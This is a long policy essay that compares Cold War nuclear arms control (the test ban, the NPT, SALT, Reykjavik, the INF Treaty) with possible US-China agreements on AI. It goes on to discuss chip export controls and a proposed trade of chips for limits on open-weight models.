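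Deciding where to draw the line would be harder for AI than it was for atomic energy. In 1946 there was almost no civilian atomic industry to disrupt, while companies all over the world now depend on AI chips. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also argue, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually. A country that slightly exceeded a limit on chips might gain only a slight advantage, which makes small violations less dangerous but also harder to sort into those that deserve a response and those that don't.

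### The importance of who is ahead

How well the comparison fits depends on the size of the lead. If the United States followed Aschenbrenner's advice and pulled far ahead before negotiating, it would be roughly where it was in 1946, when it had a monopoly on atomic weapons and offered to share the peaceful benefits in return for controls. It even promised to give up its own weapons eventually, which is more than Aschenbrenner would offer China, but the Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb.

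Aschenbrenner could reply that a few atomic bombs gave the United States only a weak lead, while superintelligence would give it a decisive one. Beijing might then have no choice but to accept a deal. But it would also have more to fear than Stalin did if the United States broke its promises, and a stronger reason to act before the American lead became decisive.

If China took the lead in AI, the two governments would probably swap arguments. Beijing would want to keep its best systems until inspections were working, and Washington would object to opening its laboratories first. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, and that warning would then apply to a Chinese proposal.

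Even a small lead can make a deal harder to reach if the two sides disagree about its size. In 1946 Truman bargained as though the American atomic monopoly would last for many years, while Stalin was already working to end it. American officials and Chinese state media describe the lead in AI very differently, and negotiators would need a common estimate of it before they could agree on a timetable that both sides considered balanced.

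## Nuclear agreements and detente between Washington and Moscow, 1962–1991

Washington and Moscow made their first major nuclear agreements in 1963, seventeen years after they failed to put atomic energy under international control. By then both had hydrogen bombs, and neither expected to give them up. Over the next three decades they limited testing, worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and eventually destroyed some of their own missiles. They did some of this as relations improved and some while arming opposite sides in a war.

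### Cuba, Berlin and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes found the Soviet Union building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. John F. Kennedy blockaded the island, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. Nikita Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

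Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between the capitals. The agreement required no disarmament, only that each side believe the other might want to avoid an accidental war. The two governments first used the hotline in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, in which they supported opposite sides.

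A ban on nuclear tests took longer. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but Moscow resumed in 1961 and Washington soon followed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes this moratorium as a partial success that then failed. Kennedy wanted a treaty banning all tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans asked for seven a year and the Soviets offered three.

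The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could monitor the other without sending inspectors (The Daily Item, *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone*, 2013). *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes both the end of the earlier testing moratorium and the treaty's terms to pressure within each country for more testing. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

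Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg to argue that this agreement, though limited on paper, also helped to settle the most dangerous political dispute of the Cold War. In 1958 and again in 1961, Khrushchev had demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside Communist East Germany. Trachtenberg thinks Khrushchev did this partly because he feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and try to change the borders drawn after the Second World War.

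By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering an explicit trade, in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce the bomb, but he was unwilling to force this on an ally. The test ban achieved much of it indirectly, because a country that signed could not easily develop a bomb. American and Soviet officials came to understand that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone as long as West Germany had no nuclear weapons. The United States also agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, which protected the West Germans and gave them something to lose if they built a bomb.

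Fear of war and the failure of Khrushchev's gamble in Cuba came before the test ban and the understanding over Germany, which arrived together. Relations improved only after that, with a few years of lower tension. Supporters of a broad settlement can fairly point out that the treaty depended on more than a shared dislike of nuclear tests, though supporters of limited agreements can answer that nobody had to negotiate a package or sign anything about Berlin. Because the understanding was tacit, neither government had to defend a public concession.

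Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* reported that West Germans feared the test ban, combined with a nonaggression pledge, would raise East Germany's diplomatic standing and erode their hope of reunification. Kennedy's government reassured them and the Senate by promising to keep competing with the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told senators that the ban might even increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground.

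### Stopping other countries from getting the bomb

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. American officials had thought China desperately poor, and they now worried that many other countries could build a bomb too. McNamara had listed India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden, Israel and West Germany as possibilities. A war between two small nuclear powers might draw in the United States and the Soviet Union, and a country with its own bomb would be harder for either of them to coerce.

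The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. It would have given West Germany a part in NATO's nuclear operations, which Moscow could not accept. In the second half of 1966, both sides made concessions. Washington quietly dropped the plan, and Moscow stopped insisting that Washington disown it publicly. Moscow also accepted West Germany's permanent seat on a NATO committee that discussed nuclear planning, and stopped pressing for treaty language that would have explicitly forbidden existing NATO arrangements under which allied soldiers trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime.

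Throughout the negotiations between Washington and Moscow over the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, which got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* opens with Senator George Aiken defending this mixture of war and cooperation to a Soviet journalist in January 1969. Aiken expected more small wars but said that "allowing a large war with the use of nuclear weapons would be insane."

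Historians disagree about how the Vietnam War affected the NPT. Cameron thinks evidence that India was moving toward a bomb finally persuaded the superpowers to compromise. The dissertation *Into the bargain* emphasizes that Lyndon Johnson was willing to give up the NATO fleet for a treaty because he wanted to quiet opposition to the war at home. But the war also made him less willing to give countries without the bomb the security assurances they asked for. The dissertation concludes that the Cold War obstructed the NPT more than it helped, and that detente was more a result of nuclear diplomacy than its cause.

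Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain US-Soviet cooperation on nonproliferation by comparing the superpowers to members of a cartel. Washington had seen with France, and Moscow with China, that an ally with nuclear weapons could become difficult. But if only one superpower restrained its friends, the other could exploit this by letting its own friends arm. They therefore had to "collude," each putting pressure on the states it could influence. Forcing every country to comply would have taken too many resources, so they also needed terms that most countries would accept voluntarily.

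This explains why enemies would cooperate, but it may overstate how steadily they did so. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the approach of nuclear parity, which pushed both powers to accept the situation in Europe. He also thinks both powers put their wider strategic aims ahead of stopping the spread of the bomb when the two conflicted. For example, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's help against them. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being."

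The terms that brought other countries into the NPT are often called its grand bargain, although they settled no quarrel between Washington and Moscow. States without the bomb promised not to acquire it in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. Both benefits were weaker than they sounded, because members could still share civilian technology with countries that had not signed, and the nuclear powers promised only to pursue talks on disarmament, not to conclude them.

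Most states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms. Cameron, drawing on Matthew Harries's research, argues that they valued being safe from their neighbors' bombs more than they resented the inequality. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa stayed out, and France and China did not join for more than twenty years. Even some signatories suspected that the superpowers were arranging the world to suit themselves. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep dangerous AI from everyone else, other countries would probably suspect the same of them and might need to be offered more than a vague promise.

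### Telling the enemy about locks

The superpowers could also make each other's weapons safer. Permissive action links were locks that kept anyone from arming an American warhead without a code. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar.

McNaughton gave away an idea that Soviet engineers could develop for themselves, so he revealed little about American warheads. Sharing a design is riskier, and in the early 1990s the Clinton administration declined to give this technology to China for fear of teaching it too much about American weapons. In a study of such cases, which Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding found that rivals can easily share simple safety measures, while complex ones require engineers to work closely together and governments to trust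 each other more. An AI company could likewise publish the discovery that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, but it would be much more reluctant to let Chinese engineers examine the model.

### Linkage and the detente of 1972

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, took office in January 1969 believing that their predecessors had separated arms control too much from other issues. At a press briefing that February, Kissinger described two schools of thought. In the 1950s, people had argued that the great powers must settle their political disputes before limiting arms. Later, the arms control school, to which he had belonged, treated the arms race as a separate problem. Ten years of negotiations had produced the NPT, but the number of weapons and the level of tension had both risen.

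Kissinger could think of many crises caused by political quarrels but hardly any caused by the balance of arms. He and Nixon wanted enough political progress to show good faith, though not a complete settlement, because otherwise arms talks might become a "safety valve" that allowed Moscow to cause trouble elsewhere at less risk. In a letter to his defense secretary, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, Nixon gave an example from August 1968. When the Soviet ambassador asked to see President Johnson, Johnson received him quickly, expecting to set the date of a summit, but the ambassador told him that Soviet troops were invading Czechoslovakia.

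Nixon delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which Moscow wanted, while seeking Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and calming the Middle East. He insisted that progress on one subject was not "a condition" of progress on the others. But he told Charles de Gaulle that he opposed an arms agreement without political progress because it would create "a sort of euphoria of peace." In the spring of 1969 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, warned that the delay was making Moscow more suspicious.

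Linkage did little for Nixon in Vietnam. By late 1970 neither Soviet influence nor American bombing had ended the war, the opening to China had not yet happened, and he needed a success to show voters. Congress was also turning against new weapons, and the Senate had approved his missile defense system by a single vote in August 1969. Nixon now needed an arms agreement too badly for a threat to withhold one to work. According to Cameron, the White House then sped up the arms talks, which it had once meant to hold back.

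Moscow also separated the two subjects. In May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbors and stepped up the bombing. Soviet leaders still received him. Nixon's version of linkage was complicated, and his speechwriter William Safire wrote in an account of the road to the summit that it "made a model of a DNA molecule look simple."

The clearest success was in Germany. West Germany signed a treaty in 1970 accepting the postwar borders but refused to ratify it until Moscow agreed to secure Western access to Berlin. Moscow, in turn, would not bring the Berlin agreement into force until West Germany ratified the treaty. Both took effect in June 1972. Each government badly wanted what the other was withholding, and the two issues were closely related. Each could also deliver what it had promised, whereas Moscow could not so easily deliver North Vietnam's cooperation.

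At the Moscow summit, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses and had no expiry date.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land | Just over 1,050 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656, or up to 710 if it retired older launchers | 740, or up to 950 if it retired older launchers |
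| Missile defense sites | 2 | 2 |

Limiting defenses made sense because deterrence depended on each country being able to strike back. If one country could strike first and shoot down the missiles the other had left, the other would have to build more to be safe. With hardly any defenses, both could be confident of striking back, so neither had to match every launcher the other built.

The United States accepted fewer launchers because it was ahead in putting several warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not restrict. It also kept developing a new submarine missile and a new bomber. Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" by counting weapons while accuracy and speed improved. Cameron responds that Washington needed those improvements to reassure its allies and win over conservatives at home. Either way, the competition moved to whatever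 the agreement left out. Similarly, a cap on computing power for AI would tend to push developers toward better algorithms, which is one reason MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research too.

The two leaders also signed a statement of Basic Principles declaring that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with good relations. Brezhnev valued it as recognition that the Soviet Union was America's equal. Americans read it as a promise not to exploit trouble in the Third World, but Soviet leaders had never agreed to stop supporting revolutions there.

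In 1972, Washington and Moscow worked on arms control and a better relationship at the same time, along with Berlin and trade, and neither arms control nor the better relationship clearly came first. This was the closest the Cold War came to a grand bargain before Gorbachev, but the agreements were separate, each with its own rationale, and they left Vietnam, the Middle East and most of the Third World unsettled.

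### How detente came apart

Nixon had promised the Soviet Union normal trade terms. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted to withhold them from Communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to press the Soviet Union to let Jews leave. Kissinger had raised the matter privately with Moscow, and the number of Jews allowed to leave had grown to about 35,000 in 1973. Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment anyway, and it became law in January 1975. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within two weeks, and the number of Jews who left that year was down to about 13,000.

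The amendment was also a form of linkage, and its supporters thought they were using American leverage for a good cause. But it wrote into law a demand that Soviet leaders had been willing to meet only quietly. It also took away a reward that Kissinger had counted on to keep Moscow cooperative. A president who offers Beijing easier trade in return for restraint on AI would have the same problem, since Congress could reject the trade terms or add conditions of its own.

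Conflicts that the Basic Principles had failed to cover then did more damage to detente. In October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Moscow and Washington supplied opposite sides. Brezhnev threatened to send troops, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. In 1975 Cuban soldiers with Soviet arms helped one side win power in Angola, and two years later Moscow and Havana intervened in Ethiopia. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had used detente as cover. Soviet officials could reply that the Americans had pushed them out of Egypt and backed their own clients in Angola. By 1976 Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, had stopped using the word "detente."

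Negotiators nevertheless kept working on a second arms agreement. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, limiting each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with a later reduction to 2,250. Senate approval was already in doubt when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked senators to postpone their vote, and they never held it.

The arms limits outlasted detente. When the SALT I freeze expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to it. SALT II never entered into force, but both largely observed its main numerical limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them and accused Moscow of violations. The ABM Treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the hotline was never cut off.

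Even when relations were hostile, Washington and Moscow could keep an agreement that still suited them both, because each valued the other's restraint and could verify it by satellite. Making a new agreement was much harder, and they signed no major treaty limiting nuclear weapons between SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in December 1987. An agreement on AI would need constant renegotiation because the technology changes every few months, so Washington and Beijing could not leave it unchanged through a decade of poor relations.

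### Gorbachev and the package

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* notes that Moscow decided on the deployment while NATO was already debating how to modernize its own nuclear forces, a common pattern in security dilemmas. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering talks. The missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out.

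Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In what he called "new thinking," he argued that in the nuclear age a country could not make itself safe by making its rival less safe. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016).

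Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. In their briefing book, the Americans assumed that the best available result was a ceiling on missile warheads between the 5,500 they had proposed and the 6,400 the Soviets had proposed. A White House expert predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy." Gorbachev instead proposed halving long-range nuclear weapons and removing medium-range missiles from Europe, and over two days he and Reagan came close to agreeing to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether.

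The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program to build a shield against missiles, partly in space. Reagan saw it as insurance in case someone cheated or a madman got hold of a bomb, and he repeatedly compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. Gorbachev feared that the United States might use it to put weapons in space or to strike first, so he wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that the United States would not even share its milking machines.

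*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains the records from both sides. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the shield probably would not work and that the Soviet Union could cheaply defeat it with decoys and extra warheads, so he could perhaps have accepted Reagan's terms with little risk. But his adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their offer required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

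By October 30 Gorbachev had moved much closer to the American position on testing, but it was too late. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan and drive out some of his aides. The American military also objected that without ballistic missiles it would need huge increases in spending on conventional forces. Even if SDI had not prevented a deal at Reykjavik, the two leaders might have struggled to get their governments to carry it out.

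Gorbachev had insisted on negotiating every part of the nuclear agenda as a single package. Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package was aimed at killing SDI. In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Soviet officials that the package made further progress impossible.

Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him in a long memorandum on February 25 to "untie" the arms control package. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls the memorandum the most powerful argument for the change. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was weak and had less than two years left in office, so only a major new Soviet initiative could produce any agreement before he left. Yakovlev said little about SDI or the military balance. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making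 body, approved the change on February 26.

The two governments then negotiated over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) as a separate issue. These were land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviets made most of the concessions. Gorbachev agreed to scrap 239 new SS-23 missiles, although the Soviets said their range was only 400 kilometers. He also gave up the missiles he had wanted to keep in Asia and accepted inspections more intrusive than the Americans were ready for. West Germany, which was not a party to the talks, agreed to give up its Pershing missiles to remove a last obstacle.

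In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the first agreement to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. They reached the agreement while Soviet troops were still fighting American-armed rebels in Afghanistan. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador to Moscow, thought the Soviet Union's new willingness to accept inspections became a symbol of growing trust and made further progress possible.

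The broad political settlement came after the narrower arms deal. Soviet troops left Afghanistan by February 1989. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that year without Soviet intervention, and Germany reunited in 1990. Deeper cuts followed only in July 1991, when Washington and Moscow signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to reduce their long-range arsenals. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. This sequence fits well with Hans Morgenthau's distinction between arms control, which rivals can manage, and real disarmament, which requires them to end their contest.

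### Danger, weakness or leadership?

Fear only partly explains the end of the nuclear confrontation. It helps explain why both sides wanted to limit nuclear weapons, but does much less to explain why they succeeded in 1987 after failing in 1983. Reagan and Gorbachev both hated nuclear weapons, and the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 showed Soviet leaders, on a small scale, what a nuclear war would do. But the two countries had been able to destroy each other since the 1960s, and for most of that time they had kept building weapons.

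Soviet economic weakness fits the timing somewhat better. Military spending was a heavy burden on a stagnant economy, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce it. This also helps explain why Moscow made most of the concessions. But the economy was already in trouble in 1983, when the Soviet leadership walked out of the talks, and medium-range missiles accounted for only a small part of Soviet military spending. Weakness may lead a country to make concessions, as Gorbachev did, but it can also make a country more suspicious and unwilling to give up any weapons.

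That leaves a large role for the leaders. American experts knew a good deal about Soviet interests and the Soviet economy, yet they failed to predict Gorbachev's offers at Reykjavik. Reagan mattered too. He overruled his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads. But Gorbachev did not act alone. Every Politburo member who spoke in February 1987 supported untying the package, including two who later criticized the treaty. His colleagues were probably willing to let him try a new policy because the Soviet Union was weak, but he chose that policy based on his own beliefs.

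The same three forces shaped earlier agreements, in different proportions. Fear mattered most in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 the United States was tired of the Vietnam War, while the Soviet Union was gaining strength and wanted recognition of it, so a failing economy does not explain Soviet concessions that year.

Hopes for a Chinese Gorbachev warrant caution. Economic pressure led Soviet leaders to seek relief from the arms race, but China's economy does not force it to seek relief from an AI race, so Washington has little reason to expect one-sided concessions. Chinese leaders also know that the Soviet Union collapsed, as Mark Beall's Chinese counterpart reminded him.

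In a book described in the National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017), Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the summits from 1985 to 1991 greatly reduced each side's sense of threat. But they also argue that old Cold War assumptions led the leaders to miss chances for further arms cuts and for solutions to Third World conflicts, which helped keep Russia from joining the rest of Europe. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that renewed competition is eroding the system the superpowers built together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

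### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She found that many of them use it as a warning, as a source of ideas about deterrence, or as proof that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and that these uses do not depend on the two technologies being alike. The comparison is less reliable as a source of treaties to copy, because differences between the technologies affect almost every agreement described here.

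The missiles that Nixon and Brezhnev negotiated over belonged to their governments, but private companies build the most advanced AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning from Kissinger and Graham Allison that companies competing for first place may give too little weight to national interests. A president could order the military to stop deploying a missile, but would probably need new laws to stop a company from training a model. The company could sue, lobby Congress or threaten to move abroad. Beijing has more direct power over its companies, so each side might doubt that the other could, or would, apply the rules equally. But companies can exchange some safety information across borders without waiting for a summit, which Soviet missile designers could not freely do.

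AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons. The SS-20 missile had none, so destroying every SS-20 took nothing from civilians. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, and the NPT allowed countries to keep it. But a reactor and a bomb need different equipment and usually different fuel, while the same AI model might design both a medicine and a pathogen. Negotiators could try to ban particular uses of AI, but governments could not see those uses by satellite as they could see missile silos. Negotiators could also limit the computing power behind all uses, but this would do much more harm to the economy.

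The capabilities of missile launchers changed slowly enough for the two sides to spend two and a half years negotiating SALT I. AI developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after they release it, and they will have replaced it long before diplomats finish a treaty. For this reason, the argument over SDI at Reykjavik may be the most useful precedent. Gorbachev and Reagan could agree about weapons that existed but not about SDI, a missile shield that did not yet exist, because each imagined the future version that mattered most to him. They made progress, including the INF Treaty, once they set SDI aside. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree on tests for existing models and leave superintelligence for later. But the INF Treaty was worth having even without a settlement on SDI. If future AI systems are the main danger, an agreement that leaves them out may miss what the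 two countries most need to control.

The last difference is that an AI system outside human control could do great harm even if neither government had chosen to attack. Nuclear deterrence aims to influence a government that is deciding whether to attack. Nuclear accidents and false alarms were real dangers, but a false alarm could kill millions only if somebody then decided to fire. Equal numbers of missiles could make both superpowers safer by ensuring that each could strike back, but a second country with as many poorly controlled AI systems as the first would only double the chances of an accident.

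The test ban comes closest to dealing with a danger of this sort. Even in peacetime, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests settled on the country that carried them out as well as on others, and parents worried about it in their children's milk. Washington and Moscow agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere but continued testing underground. A similar agreement on AI would ban the most dangerous ways of developing it and let rival powers compete by safer ones. This would require a way to build more powerful AI while containing the danger, as underground testing contained most of the fallout, and nobody has yet shown that one exists.

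## What each side would trade, and who would bear the cost

Suppose the United States wants China to stop its companies from releasing powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The United States would gain 6 points from this and China would lose 2, because free models win Chinese companies users abroad. China wants better chips, which would gain it 5 points, and the United States would lose 3 because its lead would shrink.

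| Agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| China restricts open-weight models | +6 | −2 |
| The United States loosens its chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

Either deal alone would leave one government worse off, so that government would refuse it. Both gain from the package, because each side values what it gets more than the other minds giving it up. Linking the deals doesn't always work, though. If the United States lost 7 from looser controls instead of 3, the package would leave it worse off by 1, and it would refuse.

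### How one quarrel can end everything

Linking issues can also destroy agreements that both governments would have kept. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a serious quarrel over AI, and the same chance for trade and for Taiwan. An AI agreement has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years if only a quarrel over AI would end it, but a 21 percent chance if a quarrel over any of the three would. The two governments might quarrel less if they had more to lose, but the yearly chance of each quarrel would have to fall to about 3.5 percent to make up the difference.

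In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded by canceling three sets of military talks, including one on avoiding accidents at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs and crime. The two governments agreed to resume climate talks that November, but didn't agree to resume the military ones until November 2023. In February 2023, before the military talks resumed, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

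Washington had never tied climate to Taiwan. Beijing later linked them on its own, so negotiating an AI agreement separately would not fully protect it. Beijing gave up contacts it could do without for a while, but it did not cut off trade, and the two countries exchanged a record value of goods that year. A channel for AI incidents would be easy to suspend in the next Taiwan crisis, especially if neither side had used it yet.

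The current trade truce links concessions that both governments can quickly take back. Washington has suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until January 10, 2027. Beijing has kept its newest rare-earth controls on hold for another two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Neither government has to trust the other for long. But if an AI agreement came up for renewal every two months, either side could threaten each time to let it lapse unless it won concessions on tariffs.

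### Mallaby's offer

Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the chip controls in 2023, now thinks Washington should consider removing or loosening them as a "sweetener" for a larger deal. He told The Wire China that he worries about powerful AI reaching both China and criminals or terrorists. During the Cold War, deterrence dealt with the Soviet Union, while the nonproliferation regime tried to keep the bomb from everyone else. Mallaby wants a similar regime for AI, with the United States and China at its core. Each government would review models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and ban open-weight versions of dangerous ones.

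Mallaby concentrates on open weights because nobody can take them back. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running downloaded copies. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, summed up the trade to him as "We give you chips, and you shut down your open-weight models." Goldsmith doubts that this would keep dangerous AI from criminals, who might get it in other ways. Mallaby mentions theft as one such way and says intruders have already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos.

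Washington might also make concessions for something China would do anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that the company was unsure how much longer it could keep its models open. But Mallaby argues that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let copies spread abroad, where they would mostly harm Western networks. If so, the promise worth seeking is a limit on what Chinese companies release abroad. Even that might be hard to get. Mallaby's Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate.

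### Do the chip controls work?

How much Washington would give up depends on how well the controls work. Mallaby judges them by China's models, which he says are about six months behind America's. His claim that the American lead has shrunk under both Biden and Trump is doubtful, because Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months and a more recent estimate puts it at up to nine.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at Biden's National Security Council, judges them by China's supply of chips. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), a debate with Mallaby, he estimated that Huawei would make at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap will grow to 17 times within two years. McGuire was not surprised that DeepSeek built a good model in 2025, because a developer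 could still do that with relatively few chips. He expects the shortage to hurt more as training runs grow, and by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips at home to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The controls almost certainly limit how much computing power China has, since Chinese companies complain of shortages. It's harder to say how much this has held back their best models, because Chinese developers can smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad and train on the answers of American models. Nobody knows how they would have done without the controls, so a steady seven-month lag could mean that the controls achieve nothing or that they are all that keeps China from catching up. McGuire's forecast offers a better test, because if he is right, the lag should grow noticeably by 2028. The controls would then be worth more in a negotiation in two years than they are today,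 and Washington should be slow to trade them away.

More fundamentally, Mallaby argues that the controls made an enemy of the country whose help the United States most needs against terrorists. McGuire said Biden's officials had considered this but judged that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than having a large American lead, and doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. McGuire still thinks the two countries could agree to stop anyone from getting AI-made biological weapons, because no government wants them to spread. He sees no need to supply China with advanced chips in return.

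Singer wants Washington to reject "chips for safety" now, as it did in 2024. This makes sense for the exchanges about testing that he proposes, since both countries would gain from them without a concession on chips, and trading chips for dialogue alone would be a waste. It is less convincing for a ban on open-weight models, because Chinese companies would lose customers. Chips might be a fair trade for that ban.

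Offering China better chips could also win only limited concessions. China Focus, drawing on the political scientist William Norris, argues that economic pressure cannot make a state give up an interest it considers existential. The same is probably true of economic offers. Beijing might give up some open-weight releases in exchange for better chips, but it is unlikely to stop making its own chips, because it sees domestic production as protection against economic pressure.

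### Trading the controls too early

Mallaby would not lift the controls before China agreed to anything, because Washington can't bargain with a concession it has already made. But Washington has already eased some of the controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The chips have to pass through the United States for laboratory testing, and Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on many such chips at the same time (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Washington did not ask Beijing to restrict Chinese models in return.

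From December 2025 through May 2026, the department approved sales of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of what sellers had asked for (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Few arrived at first. Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and each company had to keep most of the chips it could buy outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth before it stopped shipping the chips in November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed weak sales on a "paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own chips.

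If Beijing doesn't much want the H200, Washington can't get much for it. In the opening example, if the chips were worth only 1 to China instead of 5, Beijing would lose by accepting the package. To get Beijing to accept, Washington would have to offer newer chips or the machines that make them, and the United States would lose more by giving those up.

On November 19 the administration tightened the rules on another way Chinese companies gained access to American chips. They had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, where the controls on shipments to China did not apply.

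| What a Chinese company might want | American rule at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips | Banned |
| H200 chips shipped from the United States | BIS considers each application separately |
| H200 chips already in another country | BIS normally refuses |
| Computing power in a data center abroad | The center's suppliers need a license if it provides more than roughly 760 H200 chips' worth to Chinese companies and those from other embargoed countries |
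| Chips that might arrive through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Sellers need a license to ship there, with an exception for American-owned buyers |

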